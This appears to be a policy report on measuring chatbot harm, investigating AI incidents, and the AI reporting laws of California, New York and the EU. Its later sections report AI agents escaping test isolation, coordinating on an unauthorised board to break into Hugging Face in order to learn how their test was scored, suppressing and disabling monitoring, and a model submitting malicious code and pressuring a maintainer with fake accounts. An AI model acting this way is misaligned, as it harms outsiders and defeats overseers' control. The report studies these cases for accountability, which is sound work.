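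Trends are also hard to measure from logs. Sharma and colleagues rated more than 500,000 older conversations on which users had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. More people were discussing relationships and other risky subjects, but the rate rose within those subjects too. The data can't show whether the models became worse, users became more willing to confide in them, or different people started giving feedback.

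A provider can't rely on complaints to find this kind of harm either. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for it received a higher share of thumbs up from users than average.

### Surveys and patient records

Researchers can survey people about what happened after a chatbot conversation ended. STV News' *Around one in three people have turned to AI for mental health* reports that 37 per cent of 2,000 people polled by Censuswide for the charity Mental Health UK had used a chatbot to support their mental health or wellbeing. In the same poll, according to Healthcare Management's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support*, 20 per cent of those users said a chatbot had helped them avoid a possible crisis, and 9 per cent said it had triggered self-harm or suicidal thoughts.

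Roughly 150 people reported an averted crisis and 67 reported harm. The difference is not a net benefit, because the same person may be in both groups and the two outcomes are not equally serious. It is also impossible to know how these people would have felt that week without the chatbot.

The apparent size of a problem also depends heavily on the question asked. In the poll, 11 per cent of users said a chatbot had triggered or worsened symptoms of psychosis, while OpenAI detected possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users. These figures cannot be used to check each other. The poll covers people who sought support, over any period, and relies on their own account of their symptoms, whereas OpenAI's figure covers everyone who used ChatGPT in a week and relies on what they typed.

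Medical records give more direct evidence of injury because a clinician has examined the patient. Aarhus University's *New research* describes how psychiatrists in Denmark screened the records of nearly 54,000 patients with mental illness. They found 181 notes that mentioned chatbots, according to Futurism, and identified 38 patients whose notes were compatible with harm, most often worsened delusions.

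The figure of 38 in 54,000 includes only cases in which the patient mentioned a chatbot and someone wrote it down, so it isn't the rate of harm. Such entries increased over time, but Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the study, told NR Times (*AI chatbots may worsen mental illness, study warns*) that part of the increase probably reflects greater awareness among staff. Recorded cases could therefore rise even as a provider's safeguards improved.

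### The Oxford trial of medical advice

None of these methods shows what a chatbot caused. A randomised trial can, because chance decides who uses it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 adults in the UK for a trial run from Oxford. It worked as follows:

1. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone falling ill at home and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance.
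2. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions that could explain each scenario.
3. The researchers randomly gave each participant one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or told them to use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.
4. Participants chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers collected 600 responses for each of the four groups.

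They also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People without a chatbot had 1.76 times the odds of naming a condition correctly compared with people who used one, and the two groups did about equally well at choosing what to do.

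The transcripts show why the models' knowledge often didn't make it into users' answers. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important symptoms. Depending on the model, a relevant condition came up in only 66 to 73 per cent of conversations, and even then many users didn't include it in their answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of which were right, and users were hardly better than chance at picking the right ones. Small differences in wording could also lead to very different advice. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar messages, and a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

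Tests without human participants would have missed this. Models sometimes scored above 80 per cent on exam questions about the same conditions while fewer than 20 per cent of their users got the scenario right. The researchers also replaced the participants with models acting as patients. These simulated patients did better than real people, and their results only weakly predicted which scenarios people would find hard.

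The participants weren't ill, so the trial measured decisions rather than injuries. Someone with a headache may describe it more or less fully than a volunteer reading about one. All three models date from 2024. Users may get better questions from newer ones, but a higher exam score would not be evidence of that.

### Newer trials and tests

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a feature that advises people how urgently to see a clinician. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested it on written cases. The feature recommended too little urgency in 51.6 per cent of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8 per cent of cases that people could have managed at home, according to the summary in *CARE-Bench* (2026). A reply, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), attributes part of the error to the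 exam-like format. Both papers measure model behaviour, and the Oxford trial suggests that neither result would predict how real users fare.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied real patients in *Directional AI Advice*. In June 2025, a large public hospital in Sichuan, China, randomly offered a medical chatbot to half of the patients who booked online with certain doctors. The comparison covers 11,666 visits. Patients used the chatbot before 17 per cent of the visits for which they had access.

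The chatbot attached a caution to 88 per cent of its mentions of antibiotics and recommended tests without reservation 94.5 per cent of the time. Offering patients the chatbot made doctors 4.6 percentage points less likely to prescribe medicine, from a baseline of 87 per cent, and 2.7 points more likely to order a test, from a baseline of 23 per cent. For patients who used it, the estimated effects were a 27-point fall in prescriptions and a 16-point rise in tests.

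Chen and colleagues attribute this pattern to guardrails that developers add partly to avoid being sued. The experiment compared a chatbot with no chatbot, so it can't separate the effect of the guardrails from that of the model's other features. It shows that a chatbot's advice can change what a doctor prescribes, so a safeguard that looks harmless in a transcript may affect people's health. It is unclear whether patients benefited, because going without an antibiotic harms patients who need it but helps those who don't, and the researchers could not rule out that doctors were right to withhold some of the missing prescriptions. Patients offered the chatbot were 1.2 points less likely to return to the hospital within two weeks, but that result was only marginally significant and may reflect changes in where they sought care.

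*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports another trial, which varied the chatbot's behavior. Its 1,364 participants either discussed personal matters with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI for three weeks, or had no AI. People generally preferred advice from friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among participants who used the flattering AI than among those who used the neutral one. The effect is small, and a change in preference is much less serious than an injury. The design is still valuable because the groups with an AI differed only in how it behaved. A provider could test a fix for sycophancy in the same way.

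The harm from a bad answer depends on whether people act on it. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites work by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following AI advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. The Oxford participants, however, often failed to use a correct suggestion. Both findings can be true, since people may readily follow career advice and still struggle to pick one diagnosis from a list. Researchers rarely observe directly what people do with the advice. The self-diagnosis studies covered by the review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* relied largely on people's stated intentions to assess whether they would follow a chatbot or seek care.

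### Incident databases and their bias

Incident databases collect published reports of AI systems causing harm. A database records an injury only if somebody connects it with a model, a journalist or user publicises it, and the database's staff or software accept it. If injuries fell from 10,000 to 5,000 in a year while the share recorded rose from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000, the number of entries would rise from 10 to 15.

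Entries also vary in how much harm they cover. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, logged the whole Danish study as one event in its incident monitor, under the heading *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026). Another entry might cover a single rude reply. The number of entries is therefore a poor measure of whether harm is rising or falling.

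Entries are more useful as test cases. Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RealHarm*, asked whether filters would have stopped failures that had already happened. They reviewed over 700 incidents and kept 68 for which enough of the conversation was public. They then wrote a corrected version of each conversation and ran both versions through ten moderation systems, and through three general-purpose models told to act as moderators. Some of the results were:

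| System | Real failures caught, of 68 | False alarms on corrected versions, of 68 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 8 | 0 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 | 1 |
| LLM Guard | 52 | 35 |
| GPT-4o as moderator | 61 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet as moderator | 60 | 3 |

These figures are counts because the paper calculates its "false positive rates" by dividing false alarms by all alarms, instead of by the 68 corrected (harmless) conversations. The paper lists LLM Guard's rate as 40 per cent, but LLM Guard flagged 51 per cent of the harmless conversations.

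Most filters missed many failures because they checked for the wrong things. Over a third of the incidents involved false information, which a filter can't recognise without a reliable source to compare it with. Many filters also checked messages one at a time, while some failures become visible only over a whole conversation. The general-purpose models were given the full conversation and a list of hazards drawn from these same incidents. That list gave them an advantage they would lack against a new kind of failure. Catching a failure also doesn't always mean preventing it. For systems that read single messages, flagging the user's message counted as a catch even if the filter would have let the harmful reply through.

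*RealHarm* also defines harm as damage to the company that deployed the chatbot. 87 per cent of that damage was reputational, and in 69 per cent of incidents the company changed nothing afterwards. Under this definition, the collection includes a chatbot swearing at a customer if the exchange goes viral, but excludes a chatbot giving someone the wrong dose if nobody publicises it. The experiment is good evidence that standard filters would have missed many public embarrassments, but much weaker evidence about how many injuries they prevent.

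### Comparing injuries before and after a safeguard

A provider could count injuries before and after it introduces a safeguard. OpenAI's figures on crisis conversations are a similar comparison, but they count replies rather than injuries. A simple comparison of injuries would still be weak evidence that the safeguard worked, since the provider may release a new model in the same month, its users may change, and news coverage may prompt more people to report harm.

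A staggered launch avoids most of these problems. The provider picks users at random to receive the safeguard now and gives it to everyone else some weeks later. Both groups live through the same news and the same season, so a difference in injuries probably comes from the safeguard. Providers already run A/B tests in much the same way. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), conducted in Google's health app, gave three groups the same interface and varied only the instructions to the model. Its outcomes were clinicians' ratings and an immediate survey, so it couldn't detect later harm.

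The groups would have to be very large. Suppose one user in 100,000 suffers a serious injury in a month and the safeguard halves that risk. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, the provider would need about 4.7 million users in each group, and would expect about 47 injuries in the group without the safeguard and 24 in the group with it. A university can't recruit that many people, but the largest providers could use a small share of their users. They would also need to learn about the injuries, through follow-up surveys or, with users' consent, medical records. Chen and colleagues linked chatbot logs to hospital records for thousands of visits, so this is possible on a smaller scale.

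Delaying a safeguard is hard to justify if the provider already knows it works. If the provider isn't sure, or if the rollout would take weeks anyway, randomizing the order in which users get it does them little harm.

None of these studies links a provider's trust and safety programme to fewer injuries. They show that models can behave better by a given standard, that some users come to harm, and that a chatbot can change medical decisions. A provider that cites such evidence to claim it has reduced harm to people is assuming that better model behaviour led to fewer injuries.

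### What people would have done without the chatbot

Judging whether a chatbot does more harm than good requires an estimate of what would have happened to the same people without it, so even a perfect count of injuries would not settle the question.

A tool can appear to reduce harm or increase it, depending on what it is compared with. Court, Downing and Elsner (2026), in *LLMs in the Real World*, describe an American emergency centre that added machine translation so that people could text it in 55 languages. A flawed translation may save a life if the alternative is no help. But the centre already provided human interpreters for voice calls, about 4,000 times in 2024, and the new tool could be worse than an interpreter. One Nepali speaker who tested it found that it couldn't read Nepali in the Latin letters his community uses for texting. The supplier wanted to shorten response times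 for people with limited English, but nobody was measuring whether the tool did so.

For someone in distress, the alternative to a chatbot might be a friend, a helpline or nobody. Samaritans' *AI Chatbots Policy Briefing* lists stigma, cost and availability among the barriers to human help, and Mental Health UK's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support* describes chatbots as filling gaps left by overstretched services. If a safeguard turns away people who then find nobody else, the provider's figures improve even though those people may be worse off. Turning people away could also leave them better off, because a chatbot that flatters its users may draw them away from friends who would have helped more. Neither charity's evidence shows how often either happens.

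Blocked users may also move to a product with weaker safeguards. Suppose people send a provider 10,000 risky requests a day and its model gives harmful answers to 2 per cent of them, or 200. A stricter safeguard cuts the rate to 1 per cent, but 30 per cent of the requests move to a rival whose model answers 10 per cent of them harmfully. The provider's own count falls to 70, but the rival's model gives another 300 harmful answers, so the total rises from 200 to 370. At these rates, the safeguard increases the total if more than about 11 per cent of the requests move.

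The numbers are invented, and the result depends on how many people move to a rival and how bad that alternative is. According to OpenAI, the Tumbler Ridge shooter planned such a move, but individual cases can't establish what share of users do this. A provider's logs can't either, because users who recover and users who switch to a rival both stop writing.

To measure displacement, researchers could recruit people who agree to share their use of several chatbots, and follow them while a provider introduces a safeguard for a randomly chosen half of them. The researchers should ask participants whose requests were refused where they went next and whether they got help. The provider should pay for the study but leave the analysis to someone else, because the results could show that a safeguard it has advertised only moved the harm to a competitor.

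## Investigating and reporting failures

Surveys and trials estimate how much harm models do across a population, but after a particular injury, the people involved need to know what happened, who else is in danger and whether it could happen again. The companies that built the product hold most of the evidence, so the answers depend on what they saved and whom the law requires them to tell.

### From the first complaint to a confirmed repair

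Suppose the hospital that treated the girl with the painkiller overdose rings the pharmacy the next morning. The pharmacy and the model's provider would then have to work through these steps:

1. Contain the failure. The pharmacy switches off answers about children's doses, but it can leave questions about opening hours running.
2. Preserve the records. Staff copy the conversation, the leaflet the chatbot consulted and its settings, and ask the provider to keep the exact version of the model.
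3. Notify the people at risk. If 4,000 parents asked about doses that month and one answer in 500 was wrong, about eight families have a bad dose on their phones. The pharmacy should search its logs for them the same day, before anyone knows the cause.
4. Find the causes. The chatbot read a leaflet for a different strength of syrup, but investigators should also ask why nobody required a check on children's doses, and whether anyone had complained before.
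5. Report the incident to any authority entitled to hear of it. The pharmacy and the provider should also tell each other what they find.
6. Repair the fault wherever it lies, which may mean the leaflet search, the model or the launch procedure.
7. Confirm the repair before switching the answers back on.

Containing a failure can destroy the evidence of it. If a chatbot gives the wrong medication dose and an engineer rewrites its instructions, the system that made the error no longer exists when an investigator arrives. Under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must inform the authorities before altering it in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A company can usually contain the failure and preserve the evidence by saving a copy of the system before switching the feature off.

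The pharmacy can message the father through its app, while the provider may know him only as a scrambled identifier. Injured people who never used the product are harder to notify. Neither company can easily reach strangers who received a fraudster's messages, so a provider that discovers the fraud may have to notify them through the police or the messaging service.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, which complicates the last step. If the error appears once in 500 answers, someone who repeats the father's question ten times has a 98 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong, and may conclude that the father misread the screen. By the rule of three, 1,500 clean answers after a repair show only that the error is probably rarer than before. Showing that it is ten times rarer would take about 15,000.

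### Records needed to reconstruct an answer

A screenshot of the wrong dose proves that the chatbot gave it, but doesn't explain why. An investigator would also need:

- everything the model received, including the deployer's instructions, earlier messages, stored memories and retrieved documents
- everything it produced, including its private reasoning and any answer that a filter withheld
- the versions of the model and the filters, and the settings that control randomness
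- for an agent, each action in order, its result, the permissions the agent had and its messages to other agents
- the tests, complaints and approvals that came before the launch.

These records are often split between companies. The pharmacy has the leaflet, and the provider has the model's reasoning, which many deployers never see. Their contract should specify which records each company must preserve and how quickly it must hand them over after an injury.

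Keeping every conversation forever would help investigators but reduce users' privacy. A company could delete ordinary conversations after a month or two and place a hold on any that a complaint, a filter or a reviewer has flagged. The retention period needs to be longer than complaints usually take to arrive. If the pharmacy deletes chats after 30 days and the family's lawyer writes after 40, the best evidence is gone even though everyone followed the policy.

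### Reporting duties in California, New York and the EU

Laws on reporting AI incidents are new and cover only a few kinds of failure. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires incident reports and protects whistleblowers, as an expert group had advised, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. New York's rules are in the RAISE Act, which lawmakers amended in March 2026. The law firm Wiley summarizes the final version in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Both states regulate developers that used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. The EU has one set of rules for high-risk systems and another for the most powerful general-purpose models.

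| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, high-risk systems | EU, most powerful models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | In practice, December 2027 | August 2025; fines since August 2026 |
| Trigger | Catastrophic harm; death or injury from tampering with or theft of a model's weights, or from loss of control; some deception of the developer | Almost the same | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; disrupted infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | The same kinds of serious incident |
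| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure | "Without undue delay" |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | National authority | The Commission's AI Office |
| Publicity | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Anonymised summary from 2028 | No duty to publish | No duty to publish |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | Set by each country | €15 million or 3% of turnover |

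In both states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must also tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The Commission's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models defines "undue delay" more precisely. Signatories promise a first report within two days of learning that a model was involved in disrupting infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to someone's health.

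The American reporting triggers are narrow. California counts a risk as catastrophic only if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property. The girl's overdose wouldn't qualify, because it harmed only one person and a wrong answer isn't what the law means by losing control of a model. In the EU, the provider of a sufficiently powerful model might have to report the same overdose, because serious harm to one person's health is enough.

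California's reporting period starts when the developer "discovers" a critical safety incident, which gives a company a reason to put off concluding that one has occurred. New York's 72-hour period is harder to delay. It starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, according to the New York State Senate's text, or once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that one has, according to Wiley's summary.

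The reports can contain little detail. California's form covers the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the developer was using the model internally. IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, lists the same four items for New York. Neither list includes the cause, the people affected or the repair. New York's new office can require more by regulation, including information gathered after an incident. California allows developers to amend their reports when they learn more but doesn't require it.

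Outsiders can't yet tell whether the California system works. Its reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the first anonymised summary isn't due until 2027, so even the number of reports filed isn't public unless someone chooses to announce it. Members of the public can also report incidents through a portal on Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center page, but the state is required to review only the reports from developers.

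The fines give large companies little reason to report something embarrassing. In California they apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. A smaller frontier developer must also report, but faces no penalty under the act if it doesn't. The California Department of Technology is collecting comments through its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page on which models and developers the law should cover. The law doesn't require the department to reconsider which incidents count, although that definition excludes far more harm than the limits on models and developers do.

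Federal law hasn't displaced either state's rules. President Trump signed an order against state AI regulation in December 2025, days before New York's governor signed the RAISE Act (National Law Review), but an executive order can't repeal a state statute. The Federal Communications Commission had also asked whether it could override state AI laws. *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) describes a letter from 24 attorneys general opposing the inquiry. A broad federal bill was still before Congress in mid-November 2026, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026). SB 53 gives way to any federal law that overrides it, and it lets California accept reports made under a federal system if the federal rules are at least roughly as strict.

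### Protection for employees who speak up

A secret reporting system depends heavily on employees, because they may be the only people who know that a company should have filed a report. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing or silencing staff who warn the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a catastrophic risk or a breach of the act. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. They must show the disclosures to their directors every quarter, except that a director accused by an employee doesn't see that employee's disclosure.

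The rules on proof favour the employee. A dismissed employee must show that the warning probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the person even without the warning. An employee who wins can recover legal fees, which matters because few engineers can afford to sue a large company.

These protections cover only employees whose work involves assessing or handling the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who comes across a cover-up has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 also doesn't protect employees who talk to journalists. And it would probably not protect a reviewer who told the attorney general that managers should have reported a user like the Tumbler Ridge shooter to the police, because a shooting by a user doesn't fit the act's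 definition of catastrophic risk.

New York offers whistleblowers less protection. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final act omits the protections in earlier drafts. The EU's general whistleblower directive applies to breaches of the AI Act, and it also protects contractors and, in some circumstances, people who go to the press.

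### The Hugging Face break-in

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had broken into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing models. City & State PA (2026) reported that OpenAI had been testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. The models were supposed to be isolated, but they reached the internet. Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI disclosed the models had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in Hugging Face's security.

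OpenAI later published a technical report, notified other affected organisations and, by its own account, commissioned an independent report. METR's outside investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the test was scored.

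Sealing the route to the internet would stop that particular escape, but given those findings, the agents would still have a reason to look for another. The number of agents involved also suggests that supervisors should watch what agents say to one another as well as what each does alone. METR was able to establish these findings, but as a private organisation it has no legal power to demand documents from OpenAI or to penalise it.

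State officials do have such powers, and they began using them within weeks. A coalition led by Iowa's attorney general warned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company could face sanctions if it failed to preserve records on its models, safety policies and testing, according to Forkast. The coalition also sought answers from the company. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes the model as "released" by OpenAI, although the break-in happened during testing. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served a subpoena at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

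California sued OpenAI on 16 November partly because Bonta was dissatisfied with the company's response. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. According to the state, OpenAI instead sent "a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages (quoted in Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

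The figure of 80 is hard to interpret without those details. Eighty break-ins at other companies would be alarming, but the total might also include agents that only opened a forbidden file. The alleged refusal matters more than the number because, if the state is right, the authority investigating the incidents could not find out how serious they were.

The rest of the case concerns what OpenAI knew. The California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of knowingly testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and monitoring. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable". The complaint alleges that OpenAI overlooked obvious signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped their test environment. If the company's records confirm this, they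 would be much stronger evidence of fault than the attack itself, because a single attack can surprise even a careful tester.

California relies on two older bodies of law:

- The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. The state says OpenAI's promises about safety misled the public.
- Public nuisance covers unreasonable interference with rights that everyone shares. The state says rogue agents could endanger power grids, hospitals and banks.

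Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones, and to impose civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of the 80 alleged incidents as one violation, the penalties would come to about $200,000. The total could be far larger if the court instead counted misleading statements or the people they reached. An order to change its practices would probably matter more to OpenAI than the penalties, since it could restrict how the company tests its models.

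Boone, Barmann and Smalley all describe the claims without mentioning SB 53. The state could still rely on it indirectly, because breaching another statute can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. But SB 53 is a poor fit for the break-in. Nobody is known to have died or been injured, and no report suggests a billion dollars of damage. OpenAI could dispute nearly every part of the remaining trigger, which requires a model to use deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

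A later disclosure by OpenAI comes closer to a reportable incident. In early October, the company reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. Whether this had to be reported depends on whether the agents used deception and how much danger they created, and the developer is the first to judge both. A law written to detect the loss of control over AI may therefore not have required a report when 700 agents attacked another company.

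OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out" the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. This argument also works against OpenAI, because a danger the whole industry knows about is easier to foresee. The company pointed to its published reports and stronger safeguards, and said it had engaged constructively with the attorney general. It neither confirms nor disputes the figure of 80 in the statements these journalists quote.

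OpenAI has a better point about incentives. Bonta used its October disclosure, and a research report it published a month later, as evidence against the company, which may lead other companies to publish less. Anyone who wants companies to investigate themselves honestly has to address this problem, though doing so by exempting them from lawsuits would have serious drawbacks.

### A test that reached real people

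In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and the model's cybersecurity safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project, then created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. The institute says no harm resulted. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

Testers have a good reason to remove safeguards, because a filter that blocks hacking requests would hide what the model can do if someone steals it or gets past the filter. But the test then exposes outsiders, who haven't agreed to it, to a model without the protections it would have when customers use it.

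Each organisation controlled part of the risk. The institute chose the task, connected the model to the internet and supervised the run, so it should answer for letting the model reach a stranger's project. Anthropic trained the model, so it should answer for the model's willingness to deceive people and for whether it told the institute what it already knew about that willingness. When the institute replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks. Clearer instructions from the institute would therefore not have been enough, so Anthropic bears more of the responsibility for the cause. Its newer models attacked less often in the same scenario.

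Existing reporting rules don't fit outside testing well. California's SB 53 doesn't treat giving someone a model for evaluation as deploying it, but the developer must still report any critical safety incident involving its models, whoever is running them. This incident caused no injury, and the model tried to deceive someone other than its developer, so the law probably required no report even if it applied.

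Both organisations published investigations in October, which was more than that law would have required. But each had a stake in the events it investigated. The institute had reason to emphasise the model's behaviour, and Anthropic had reason to emphasise the test's design. Before another such test, the tester and the provider should agree in writing who watches the run live, who can cut the connection, who keeps the logs and who contacts any outsider the model reaches. They should also name a third party to investigate if the test goes wrong.

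### An investigator like aviation's

Aviation has had such an investigator for decades. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board can demand records, examine wreckage and publish its conclusions, but it can't fine anyone or force an airline to follow its advice. Those powers belong to a separate regulator. Under international rules, the purpose of air accident investigations is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. American law also keeps the board's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, although the parties can use the underlying facts.

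The Hugging Face case shows why AI might need something similar. OpenAI investigated itself, METR had no legal power to compel evidence, and California has that power but is now OpenAI's opponent in court. A company facing penalties will let its lawyers decide what to hand over. An investigator that can't punish might get franker answers from engineers, and could compare incidents across companies. If every major laboratory has seen its agents escape control, as OpenAI says, someone should look for common causes. A routine audit can check a company's procedures in advance but isn't designed to reconstruct a particular failure.

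The comparison with aviation is weaker in some respects. Everyone can recognise a plane crash, and airliners seldom crash, so the board can study each one closely. AI failures are far more common and range from a rude reply to an attack on another company. If every one of the 80 alleged incidents took five investigators three months, the work would occupy 100 people for a year. An AI board would have to choose which failures to investigate, and its rules for choosing would attract lobbying.

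A government investigative body would need access to unreleased models and users' conversations. Every extra copy would give thieves another chance to steal this material, and some of the models could help them. Most of the people best able to investigate work for the companies or hope to, and the government pays less. Keeping the body's conclusions out of court would also disadvantage injured people, who may be unable to pay for their own investigation.

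A board is still worth having despite these drawbacks, but it should be small and have a strict threshold for investigations. It could investigate when a model acts against people or organisations outside the test, when someone dies or suffers a serious injury in which a model probably played a part, or when the same failure appears at several companies. Regulators and attorneys general would remain responsible for fines and orders, and could still demand the original records. The girl's overdose would be eligible for investigation, while most of the 80 incidents might need only a confidential report.

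Confidential reports would also have to cover near misses, because such a board would have almost nothing to examine under SB 53's definition. In aviation, pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for those who promptly report an unintentional violation. A similar system for AI could lower a developer's fine if the developer reported an escaped agent within 72 hours and preserved the evidence. The reduction shouldn't apply to companies that had ignored earlier warnings, as California accuses OpenAI of doing.

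## Disclosure and outside checks on a provider's claims

Until something goes wrong and investigators look into a company, outsiders mostly depend on what it publishes about itself. The main document is the system card, in which a provider reports a new model's tests, known risks and safeguards. Some providers also issue transparency reports, such as OpenAI's figures on government requests for users' data. These documents show what a company claimed and when, but not whether the claims are true.

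Suppose a company reports in a system card that its model wrongly answers two in a hundred questions about children's medicines. Anyone with an account can write some dosage questions and check the model's answers. To reproduce the company's figure, they would need its questions, its scoring rule and the version of the model it tested. Only someone with access to internal records could discover that the company had run another test, got a worse result and left it out of the card.

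### What developers report at release

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, compared 186 reports that developers published when they released models with 248 sources that appeared later. Outsiders alone produced 211 of the later sources, developers alone produced 17, and in the other 20 a developer reported on its own model and on other companies'. The researchers scored each source in seven categories, from 0 for no mention and 1 for a vague one to 2 for a result with little explanation and 3 for enough detail to interpret the result. These are the average scores of four companies' release reports:

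| Category | Google | Meta | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.47 | 1.22 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 2.00 | 1.75 | 1.29 | 1.33 |
| Unequal performance for different groups | 1.33 | 0.75 | 1.18 | 0.67 |
| Environmental costs | 1.13 | 2.75 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Privacy | 1.27 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| Financial costs | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
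| Working conditions of data labellers and moderators | 0.67 | 0 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Overall | 1.30 | 1.18 | 0.74 | 0.51 |

Across the whole study, developers' reports on their own models averaged 0.77 and outsiders' evaluations averaged 2.64. Part of this gap comes from how the researchers chose their sources. They searched for outside papers by category name and kept only peer-reviewed ones, so a paper on bias entered the sample because it covered bias, whereas a developer's report scored 0 for every category it left out. The scores also measure detail rather than quality, so a full description of a badly designed test can score a 3.

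The decline over time is harder to dismiss. In the last three quarters of 2022, release reports' quarterly average scores for environmental costs ranged from 1.43 to 2.25. In the first three quarters of 2025, none exceeded 0.27. Different developers were releasing models by then, but individual companies also disclosed less. Meta described its bias tests in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent release in the study.

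Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people at companies and non-profits that develop models. One said evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person said their organisation was playing down bias in the current political climate. Another said companies stay silent about their environmental impact to avoid looking bad. Some reasons for not evaluating or reporting were more innocent, including too few staff and a lack of good methods for measuring privacy or labour conditions. Sensitive content got the most attention, partly because a chatbot's offensive remarks embarrass the company that sells it.

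Outsiders can fill only some of these gaps. They can test a model for bias without anyone's permission, but only the developer knows whom it paid to label its data and how much it paid them. Just 8 per cent of release reports mentioned data labelling work, and outside researchers hardly covered it either.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, from Stanford CRFM, scores companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose, from training data to the effects of their models after release. In the latest edition, from December 2025, 13 companies averaged 41 points. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each.

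The average score was 17 points lower than the year before, but the researchers had changed the questions and made several harder, so the fall doesn't measure how much less companies disclosed. Only 30 per cent of the companies they contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74 per cent, which is better evidence of reluctance. For six companies, including Anthropic, the researchers had to collect the information themselves.

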